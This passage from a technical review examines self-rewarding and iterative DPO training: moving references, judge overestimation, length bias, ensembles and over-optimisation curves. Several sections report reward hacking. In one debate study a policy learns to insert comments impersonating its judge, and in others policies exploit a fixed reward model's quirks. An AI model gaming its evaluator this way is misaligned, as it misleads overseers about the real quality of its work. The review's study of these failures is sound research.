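In the stylised model, a moving reference lets a self-judge's errors accumulate, but it also lets an outside signal correct more. Gorbatovski and colleagues provide evidence on the second effect with their moving-reference method, TR-DPO, because their preference pairs came from outside the policy.

As expected, the moving reference let the policy move further from its starting point. But TR-DPO's gain didn't come just from loosening the penalty. With β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for ordinary DPO, the two policies ended equally far from the initial model in KL divergence, and GPT-4 still rated TR-DPO's answers higher.

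The speed of the updates mattered, much as it does for target networks. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, one pass through the dialogue data takes about 1,256 steps, so copying every 1,024 steps meant copying only once. That won 42.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 34.6%, while copying every 64 steps won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. The best interval was much shorter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where copying every 32 steps raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 27.7%, from 18.2% in an earlier study with the same setup. On both models, copying more often than every 16 steps made training unstable.

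The mechanism, however, is nearly the opposite of a target network's, which keeps the learning signal steady. As DPO separates a pair of answers, the pair's gradient weight shrinks from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Copying the policy into the reference resets the margin to zero and restores the weight, so old labels count again. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this keeps training from getting stuck while it moves probability towards answers outside the data. Restoring the weight is useful if the labels are good, but with a self-judge's labels it would also renew the training signal from every wrong label.

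*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) makes the comparison with target networks explicit. It replaces the fixed reference in reinforcement learning with a moving average, and takes the reward from tasks with known answers. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions with a search engine, the moving reference raised average accuracy on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise calculation of the penalty added up to another 7.7 points, so the moving reference accounted for the smaller part of the improvement.

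Their stability condition is

αβλ < 1 + ρ,

where α is the step size, ρ the share of old weights that the reference keeps, and λ the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to its weights. The limit is 1.99 at ρ = 0.99 and 2 for a fixed reference, so by this measure a moving reference is very slightly less stable. The condition also concerns only the gap between the policy and the reference. In Zhang and Ba's equations, a constant push from the reward makes the gap settle at a fixed size, while the policy and the reference go on moving together. A frozen judge with a moving reference does the same in the stylised model, where the power grows as 1 + t. With a reward based on known answers, the push fades once the policy gets them right. A self-judge's push might not.

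### Whether traits grow from round to round

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* covers the case where the standard for a good answer changes with the policy. The researchers gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained each model on its predecessor's outputs. No judge read the answers. The DPO runs always treated the latest model's answer as better than the initial model's, a crude version of a judge that prefers whatever the policy now writes.

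The traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference, but mostly did not grow when each round started from the initial model and used that as the reference. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second round. Training that only imitated the previous model's outputs rarely amplified any trait. With free-form documents, for example, it did so in only 12 of 270 runs.

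The stylised approach fits this pattern, with one adjustment. When the preferred answers come from πₜ and the rejected ones from π₀, the exact optimum of DPO is proportional to π_ref · (πₜ/π₀)^η. Let d be the change in the trait's log-odds from the initial model. Continuing from the last model (π_ref = πₜ) multiplies d by 1 + η each round, so the trait grows at any positive η. Restarting from the initial model (π_ref = π₀) multiplies d by η, so the trait grows only if η is above 1.

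At β = 0.1, one of the settings in the study, η would be 10 and the trait should have grown either way. The observed pattern makes sense only if training stopped far short of the optimum, so that the effective η was 1 or less. This is plausible for short runs on small datasets, but it means β alone can't predict whether a real loop will amplify a trait.

The growing traits did not always make the answers look bad. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the DPO outputs as coherent, although the sentences became much shorter in some runs. A developer who tracked only general quality could have missed the change.

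### The experiment that would settle it

No experiment has yet separated the effect of the judge from the effects of the reference and the policy's starting point. A direct test would start each round from the previous round's policy and try all four combinations of a frozen or current judge with a frozen or moving reference. All four runs would need the same β, the same number of steps and at least five rounds. A fifth run would use a moving-average judge. The tasks should have answer keys, which the researchers would use only for measurement.

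The most informative measurement would be the log-odds of each initial favourite, tracked separately for questions where the favourite was right and where it was wrong. In the stylised model, the log-odds rise in both groups under every schedule. If a slow judge does more than delay errors, they should fall for the wrong favourites and rise for the right ones. Co-rewarding gives some reason to expect this, because its slow teacher's labels became more accurate during training. Raising the initial policy to a power could not make the labels more accurate, since it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

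Repeating the runs with a judging prompt in place of log-probabilities would test whether the calculation applies to judges like the one Yuan and colleagues used. Adding correct answers for a small share of the questions would test the other half of the analogy. If the comparison with Q-learning holds, a current judge should spread the corrections faster than a frozen one once that share passes some threshold, and spread the errors faster below it.

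## Does choosing the top-scored answer amplify the judge's errors?

The stylised model in the last section assumed that the judge made no random errors. Real judges make many, and self-rewarding training builds each preference pair from the answers they score highest and lowest. An answer can score highest because it is the best or because the judge overrated it, so this selection favours overrated answers. Q-learning has the same problem when it takes the maximum over estimated action values, and researchers tried to fix it with the delayed copy of the network they already used for stability.

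### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose that four actions are all worth 0, and the estimate for each is off by independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the four averages 1.03. This bias grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 1.77 for sixteen.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified the overestimation caused by taking the highest estimate as a main reason Q-learning fails when it approximates values instead of storing them in a table. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the highest estimate is then too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.6ε for four actions. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and disappears when one is so much better that the errors can't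 change which ranks first.

The errors don't have to be random for the highest estimate to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if the errors in the value estimates of m equally good actions sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and C = 1, this minimum is about 0.58.

Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. If every target is too high by b, the values eventually become too high by b/(1 − γ), which is 20b at γ = 0.95. In a simulated robot task where no value could exceed 1, Thrun and Schwartz often saw one type of network learn values that were too high by 10 or more.

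### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) proposed keeping two sets of estimates, A and B, and training them on separate samples of experience. To update A, the method picks the action that A rates highest but uses B's estimate of its value. B's errors don't affect the choice, so the average bias in the four-action example falls from 1.03 to 0. When the actions differ in value, the estimate tends to be too low, because A sometimes picks an inferior action and B then values it correctly.

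He tested Double Q-learning on roulette, where nearly every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 trials, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one schedule of step sizes and at about $9.60 with another. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

Double DQN, the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, applies this idea to DQN without adding a network. The online network chooses the action, and the target network supplies its value:

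y = r + γ Q( s′, argmax Q(s′,a′; w); w̄ ).

Ordinary DQN also has a target network, but uses it both to choose an action and to estimate that action's value. It overestimated action values in all 49 Atari games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores dropped as its estimates rose sharply. A delayed copy only holds the inflated maximum fixed while the online network learns it, so the copy alone does not remove this bias.

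Splitting the two jobs brought the estimates much closer to the true values. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When the games began from positions a human player had reached, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

### How independent a delayed copy is

The split removes bias only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. If the errors are normal with the same spread and a correlation of c, the bias left in the four-action example is 1.03c. At c = 0.9, the split removes only a tenth of the bias.

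The target and online networks are identical right after each copy, so c is 1. A tuned version of Double DQN therefore tripled the time between copies. Its median score from the human starting positions was 116.7%, though it also used a different exploration rate and output layer.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Their method trains two value functions that evaluate each other's choices, and it overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the games. This overestimation fell further when the two functions shared fewer layers, and further again when they learned from separate data. But the most independent estimates didn't produce the highest scores. Two functions that shared all their hidden layers beat Double DQN's overall score by 31%, while two separate networks beat it by 23%. Giving the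 separate networks separate data hurt their performance substantially.

In continuous control, where the policy changes slowly, the delayed copy was even less useful as a second estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, used a target network that kept 99.5% of its old weights at each update, and found it too similar to the current network. Their method, TD3, trains two value networks and builds the target from the lower of the two estimates. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the policy avoids underrated actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates do. If both networks make the same error, taking the minimum does not remove it.

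The table gives the average total reward on four simulated robots. All four versions share TD3's other improvements.

| How the target limits overestimation | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two trained networks (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Delayed copy as second estimate | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Second trained network as second estimate | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
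| No correction | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |

On Ant, the delayed copy earned little more reward than no correction, while a second trained network nearly tripled the reward. HalfCheetah needed no correction.

### The best and worst of four answers

Suppose a judge grades four equally good answers to one prompt, with the same unit noise as in the four-action example. The highest grade averages 1.03 and the lowest −1.03, so the two answers chosen for the preference pair appear to differ by 2.06 units on average. DPO trains on this pair even though its label contains no information about quality. Averaging three gradings, as Yuan and colleagues do, shrinks the apparent gap to about 1.19 if the gradings err independently, but the winner is still random.

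An inflated score does less damage in DPO than in Q-learning, because DPO uses only the order of the two answers, while Q-learning puts the inflated number into its next target. When the answers differ in quality, picking the extremes also makes the order more reliable. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the judge's noise. The judge then orders two random answers correctly about 65% of the time, but the highest- and lowest-scored of four about 76% of the time. Only a fifth of the apparent gap between those two is real (0.46 of 2.30 units), so a developer shouldn't treat the size of the gap as a measure of quality. As the policy's answers become more alike, the real part shrinks and the labels become closer to random.

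A developer can apply the double estimator without a second model by using one set of gradings to choose the pair and a second set to score it. If the two answers are equally good, the gap between their new scores averages zero. This removes noise that differs from one grading to the next, but not errors the judge makes every time it reads the same answer.

### Errors that repeat across prompts

Random errors mostly cancel because they push the policy in different directions on different prompts, but an error that the judge repeats across prompts adds up. Yuan and colleagues had about 4,000 pairs in their first round. In a set of that size where length is unrelated to quality, random errors would typically leave the longer answer's wins and losses about 63 apart. A judge that favored length enough to pick the longer answer 60% of the time would give it 800 more wins than losses.

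Sampling more candidates amplifies whatever the judge responds to, whether quality or length. Suppose the answers are equally good, the judge's grades again have unit noise, and each standard deviation of extra length raises the grade by half a unit. The chosen answer is then longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.50 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.92 with four and 1.58 with sixteen.

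A frozen judge applies the same length preference every round, so answers can keep getting longer if each round starts from the previous round's policy. A co-trained judge may also become more sensitive to length, as Nik Khah's models did during ordinary post-training.

The effect on scores can be large. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the standard self-rewarding loop on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Over three rounds, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, but the average length of its answers rose from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Its length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.52% to 24.01%. These figures don't show whether the judge's preference for length grew or stayed the same and affected all three rounds.

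### Correcting for length

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, remove this preference when they build the pairs. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. It scores an answer by

β log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) ) − α|y|,

where π is the latest policy, πref the one before it and |y| the answer's length in characters. The first term is the implicit DPO reward that CREAM also uses. Each round takes the best and worst of 16 answers. Without the penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones on average. Chen and colleagues choose α to bring this difference as close to zero as possible, and α = 0.023 reduced it to −21.

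They also mix in some preference data from the original DPO training, which they call replay. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one round. The starting model, which has 7 billion parameters, had a win rate of 12.69%.

| Length penalty | Win rate, no replay | Average length | Win rate, half replay | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.32% | 2,570 | 15.92% | 2,600 |
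| α = 0.023 | 18.88% | 2,109 | 19.03% | 1,848 |
| α = 0.046 | 14.40% | 876 | 14.91% | 1,185 |

The right penalty accounts for most of the gain, and doubling it loses most of that gain. But part of the benefit comes from the measure, since a length-corrected win rate favours methods that control length. The penalty raised the uncorrected win rate from 15.37% to 19.31% without replay, but lowered it slightly, from 19.08% to 17.67%, with replay.

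After two rounds, the corrected win rate was 8.02 points above the starting model's. In a second experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was 9.35 points. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement beyond three rounds. The penalty removes one known preference, but errors unrelated to length remain.

Setting the average difference to zero also assumes that better answers aren't longer on average. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show how such corrections can overshoot. They tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct answers padded from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, penalised padding so heavily that they scored a short wrong answer above a padded correct one more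 often than not. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included a note of uncertainty.

### Agreement between two judges in one model

A model trained with DPO can judge answers either by grading them under a judging prompt or through the implicit reward that DICE uses. Zhou and colleagues compared these methods during standard self-rewarding on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model and found that the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, as often as expected by chance.

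This could mean that at least one judge is guessing, but two weak, independent judges would produce the same result. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. Zhou and colleagues found some support for the second explanation on RewardBench, where the verdicts both judges agreed on were more accurate than those of either judge alone.

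Their method trains only on pairs where the two judges agree, and adds a loss that pulls the judges' probabilities together. CREAM instead uses agreement between successive models. Their method also averages over several judging prompts and both orders of the answers, and penalises length in later rounds. Over three rounds, its length-corrected win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92%, while that of standard self-rewarding went from 10.65% to 10.74%. Training with an outside reward model reached 15.91%.

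Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round with one part removed at a time. The win rate was 22.69% without the loss that pulls the judges together, 22.43% without the agreement filter, and 23.44% without the length penalty, so no single part explains the lead over standard self-rewarding. The answers still doubled in length over the three rounds, from 953 to 1,941 characters, so the two judges may share a preference for length that comparing their judgments can't reveal.

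In principle, the added loss also makes the judges' agreement less informative. Agreement is evidence that a verdict is right because the judges could have disagreed, and judges trained to agree may do so even when both are wrong. This problem did not appear within three rounds. On the instruction-tuned model, the accuracy of the agreed verdicts rose from round to round, whereas it fell under standard self-rewarding. A longer run would be a better test, because the two judges share all their weights.

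### Ensembles of reward models

A more direct way to get several opinions is to train several judges. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

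They tested these rules by picking the best of up to 12,500 answers, which is a severe test of selection. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles raised final quality by about 30%, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, however, selecting by the plain average still led to over-optimisation, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can pull the average up. Selecting by the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented this.

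Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

All five of those reward models came from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether that matters by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuning each into five reward models. When one reward model gave an answer the highest score among several, others from the same pretraining run also overrated that answer, while reward models from different pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. The difference persisted at all three model sizes tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

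Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from one run, but neither eliminated the problem. Depending on the task, the policies still learned to write summaries that were too short or too wordy, or to overuse formulaic answers, because every reward model in the ensemble made the same mistake.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need by sharing weights, as in *UMM-RM* (2025). *UMM-RM* also cites a comparison in which reward models with separate adapters were less prone to reward hacking than ones that differed only in their output layer. This is consistent with Double Q-learning, where sharing fewer layers also reduced the bias.

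### Can an older copy serve as the second judge?

The evidence suggests that an older copy of a judge would be a weak second estimator. It shares its pretraining with the current judge, and shared pretraining was enough to make the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues overrate each other's picks. It also shares all the fine-tuning done before it was saved, which those reward models did not. Double DQN shows that such a copy can still remove some of the bias, mainly if it has had time to diverge from the current version. But the older the copy is, the less accurate it may be on the current policy's answers.

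No study covered here measures this directly for self-judges. The test needs several answers to each of many prompts, with human ratings or an answer key. The current judge and the older copy would score every answer, and the researchers would put all the scores on the same scale as the ratings. Let e be the current judge's score minus the human rating, and e′ the older copy's score minus the same rating. The researchers would then take the current judge's favourite answer to each prompt and compute

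R = ( average e′ on the favourites − average e′ on all answers ) / ( average e on the favourites − average e on all answers ).

R ranges from near 0, when the older copy shares almost none of the errors that made the current judge overrate its top-scored answers, to near 1, when it shares nearly all of them. In the four-action example, R equals the correlation c. R is more informative than a plain correlation between e and e′, which would count the human raters' random mistakes as errors that the judges share.

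The researchers should compute R for copies of the judge from one round ago, several rounds ago and the start of training, for a model from a different pretraining run, and for a second grading by the current judge. If R is about as high for the older copies as for the second grading, the delay adds no independence, and a developer could get the same protection by having the current judge grade twice.

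## How long does a fixed judge stay reliable?

A frozen judge scores any given answer the same way throughout training, but the answers it has to score change. The judge is a fixed reward r̂(x,y) that differs from true quality r(x,y), and training moves the policy towards answers where r̂ is high. If the judge is worse at scoring those answers, its accuracy falls even though its weights stay the same. How long it stays reliable therefore depends mainly on how far the policy has moved, and only indirectly on the number of rounds.

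### Measuring the distance to the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before quality starts to fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as true quality. They used its labels to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these fixed models and tracked the gold score.

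They measured the policy's movement by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy: the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the current policy's answers. The average gain in gold score closely followed one of two curves:

- for picking the best of n answers, R(d) = d(a − bd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, because its slope is infinite there.

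The second curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d* = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain there is b·d*, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't tabulate them, so the values used here, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, are only illustrative.

| Distance d | KL | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 (the peak) | 55 | 0.74 |
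| 12 | 144 | 0.62 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

For any a and b, a policy at u times the peak distance has u(1 − log u) times the peak gain. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the peak gain and stopping at twice the distance keeps 61%, so stopping too early loses less of it than stopping too late. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 100 would return to its starting quality around step 270.

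With a larger judge, the peak comes at a higher KL. In the reinforcement learning runs, a was about the same for every judge size, while b fell smoothly as the judge grew. Because b appears inside the exponential, a small drop in b moves the peak a lot. In the example, lowering b from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to about 245 and raises the gain at the peak from 0.74 to 1.25.

The policy's size mattered much less. With the same judge, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

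A self-judge is as large as the policy, which should help it by this measure. But Gao's judges learned from labels that were correct by definition, unlike real labels. The conference version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* adds that the synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the judge approaches the gold model in size.

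### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random errors alone would not produce a peak. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with variances V and N. Among answers with score s, the average true quality is then

s · V/(V + N).

In the last section's example, this fraction was a fifth. Choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality, just by less than the scores suggest.

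Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so their judges must have had errors of another kind. They think the main cause was that the new answers differed from those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. A frozen judge cannot correct such an error because it is never trained on the new answers.

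Refitting the judge should help for the same reason. Gao and colleagues predict that if developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and refit the judge at each stage, the gain rises by b·d·log k. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same after every refit and that distances add up across stages, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k. With a frozen judge, k stays at 1 no matter how many rounds the developers run.

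### How much more labels help

A judge with more training data should remain useful for longer, but perhaps not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. If the judge has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL of at most K, the gain is at most

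σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The bound has two parts. First, a policy that stays close to one whose answers don't depend on quality can gain at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the labels can at most be used to find the best relevant answer among those.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second limit is 13.3. Ten times as many labels raise it by only 2.3. Moving the policy past this limit can't raise the bound, though the theorem doesn't imply that quality will fall. Aouad and colleagues show that the rate is achievable using a construction in which the judge's scores equal the expected true quality given the labels, so optimising the scores harder never lowers quality on average.

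They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest judge with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted the peak gain with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. These experiments measured the height of the peak, so they are weaker evidence for the recommended KL budget. The budget also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same gain.

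The theory fits self-judges only loosely. A self-judge gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which the theory's M comparisons don't include. The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without knowing anything about the answers' quality. This rules out labeling the latest policy's answers, and those labels gave Wolf and colleagues' refitted judges much of their advantage.

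### Debate with a frozen judge

The early experiments used reward models that output a number, but many current judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared sixteen combinations of policy size, judge size and reasoning mode, and found higher peak quality with larger policies and with larger judges. But it does not establish a modern version of Gao's curve. The researchers set aside their fits against KL because they could not fully reconstruct how they had processed the data, and the same learned evaluator both selected and scored the checkpoints.

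Kenton and colleagues provide a clearer test of a frozen language model judge. They measured its reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the answer key:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) ).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

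In the baseline, where the judge's MCC fell steadily, the policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its answers. In response, the frozen judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both the solution and the critique. If a share r of the judge's eight votes favours the solution, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, so the critic earns more by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

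| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Frozen judge with debate | 74.7% | Accuracy mostly holds |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% | – |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the frozen judge and the answer key. The judge's MCC also stayed stable for much longer.

Some of that stability could come from slower training. The debate run used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so its policy may have changed less in the same number of steps. But if the run had only followed the baseline's curve more slowly, it would have reached the same peak later, and its peak was higher. A lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak too, so the best control would be a baseline trained at the lower rate.

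Debate also needs safeguards. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words because a critic with no length limit won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic brought no improvement over the baseline. ECHO's frozen critic also did worse than one trained with the policy.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the policy exploited it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. The text a frozen judge reads can therefore affect its reliability as much as the judge's quality does.

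### Adding penalties as problems appear

Another approach leaves the judge fixed and corrects it from outside. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. The reward came from a fixed model of human preferences.

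In the Dynalize method, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers and their scores every five steps. It looks for undesirable habits that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and can propose one new penalty at a time. Another model then checks every answer for the penalised habits, and each one it finds lowers the policy's reward by 0.5 points. The method drops a penalty once the habit disappears from the sampled answers.

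The researchers evaluated the policies on two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
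| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising after the benchmark score had started to fall. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this as the recurring pattern in training on human preferences. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay".

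The penalties raised the peak score and reduced the later decline, so they did more than slow training. Scores still fell from their best values, by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in stories. Part of that drop may be noise, because the highest score among several checkpoints tends to be too high by chance.

These results fit those of SERPO and EvoRS, where changing the criteria also helped while the scoring model's weights stayed fixed. In Dynalize, though, a large outside model finds the bad habits. A frozen copy of the policy used in its place might miss the same habits that the judge misses.

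### A judge can fail on some tasks while helping on others

A single peak can hide large differences between tasks. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) describe an experimental, unreleased version of a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. They trained a separate 26-billion-parameter judge on about 98,000 pairs of answers that another AI model had labelled, then trained the policy against that judge.

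After 20 steps, the policy had improved by 13.2 points on a programming benchmark and 8.8 on a broad test of knowledge. But in translations from an Indian language into English, the share of outputs in English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, even though the reward included a term for using a consistent script. The policy often copied the source text instead of translating it.

The policy also lost 24 to 38 points on tests where the answer is a short phrase from a passage. It usually still found the phrase but gave it in a full sentence, which lowers the score. This is a milder failure than copying the source text.

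Raj and colleagues also changed the weights directly. Averaging the new weights with those from before training recovered 41% of the performance lost on these short-answer tests. Extrapolating past the new weights made the drop about 36% larger. Performance therefore fell further as the weights moved further in the direction that training with the judge had taken them.

The judge also couldn't detect changes in the policy's hidden reasoning, which it never saw. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The judge came from a different model family than the policy, so these failures don't depend on self-judging. They show that a fixed judge can become unreliable on one task within 20 steps while training against it still improves others.

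### Telling stability from delay

Suppose two runs follow the illustrative curve above, but one moves a distance of 1 per round and the other 0.5. After 12 rounds, the faster run is past the peak with a gain of 0.62, while the slower one is just short of it with 0.72. The slower run looks more stable only because it has moved half as far, and after 24 rounds its gain will also be 0.62. Plotting true quality against distance instead of rounds would put both runs on the same curve.

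A method that really makes training more stable changes that curve, either by giving better answers at the same KL or by reaching a higher peak. Developers should therefore compare runs at equal KL as well as after equal numbers of rounds, which requires a few measurements in every round.

**Distance from the initial model.** When iterative DPO resets its reference, the KL in the training log covers only the latest round. If distances (the square root of KL) add up, as Gao and colleagues assume, four rounds with a KL of 4 each move the policy a total distance of 8. That is a KL of 64, whereas adding the four KLs gives only 16. Computing KL directly from the initial model is safest. KL also includes changes unrelated to quality, so it works best for comparing runs that use the same training method.

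**Judge accuracy on the latest answers.** A frozen judge's score on a fixed benchmark stays the same throughout training, so it can't show whether the judge has become less reliable on the current policy's answers. Developers need labels for a sample of those answers. It helps to track the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and the share of right answers it rejects as separate rates, because a combined measure such as MCC also depends on how often the policy is right. If a judge always accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, its MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 as the policy's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. This effect can't explain the later part of Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where the policy's accuracy and the judge's MCC fell together.

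A moderate sample can be enough. With 200 wrong answers at each checkpoint, a rise in the false acceptance rate from 20% to 30% is a little over twice its standard error. If the policy is right three quarters of the time, finding 200 wrong answers takes about 800 labels.

For graded answers, developers can track the gap between judge score and true quality by fitting a line that predicts human ratings from the judge's scores on the initial model's answers. If the judge's errors are only random noise, human ratings of later answers should stay close to that line, even though they rise more slowly than the judge's scores. Ratings below the line suggest that the policy has found answers the judge systematically overrates.

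Answer length is easy to track and often gives an early warning, but tracking it is not enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that a length penalty changed the relation between KL and quality but did not prevent over-optimisation. It also found that the training loss and the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward were poor predictors of which checkpoint gave the best answers, so the usual training statistics can't replace these checks.

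### Why a few rounds may end before the peak

Most iterative DPO experiments run for two to four rounds. If each round moved the policy a distance of 1 along the illustrative curve, four rounds would reach 87% of the peak gain, with quality still rising. Quality would peak between rounds 7 and 8 and would not fall back to its starting level until round 20. Four successful rounds therefore would not show whether a judge was stable or was going to fail later.

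Rafailov and colleagues provide some evidence of where quality peaks for DPO. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human preferences between summaries, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well. When the penalty allowed the policy to move far, quality peaked after about 23,000 pairs, a quarter of the data.

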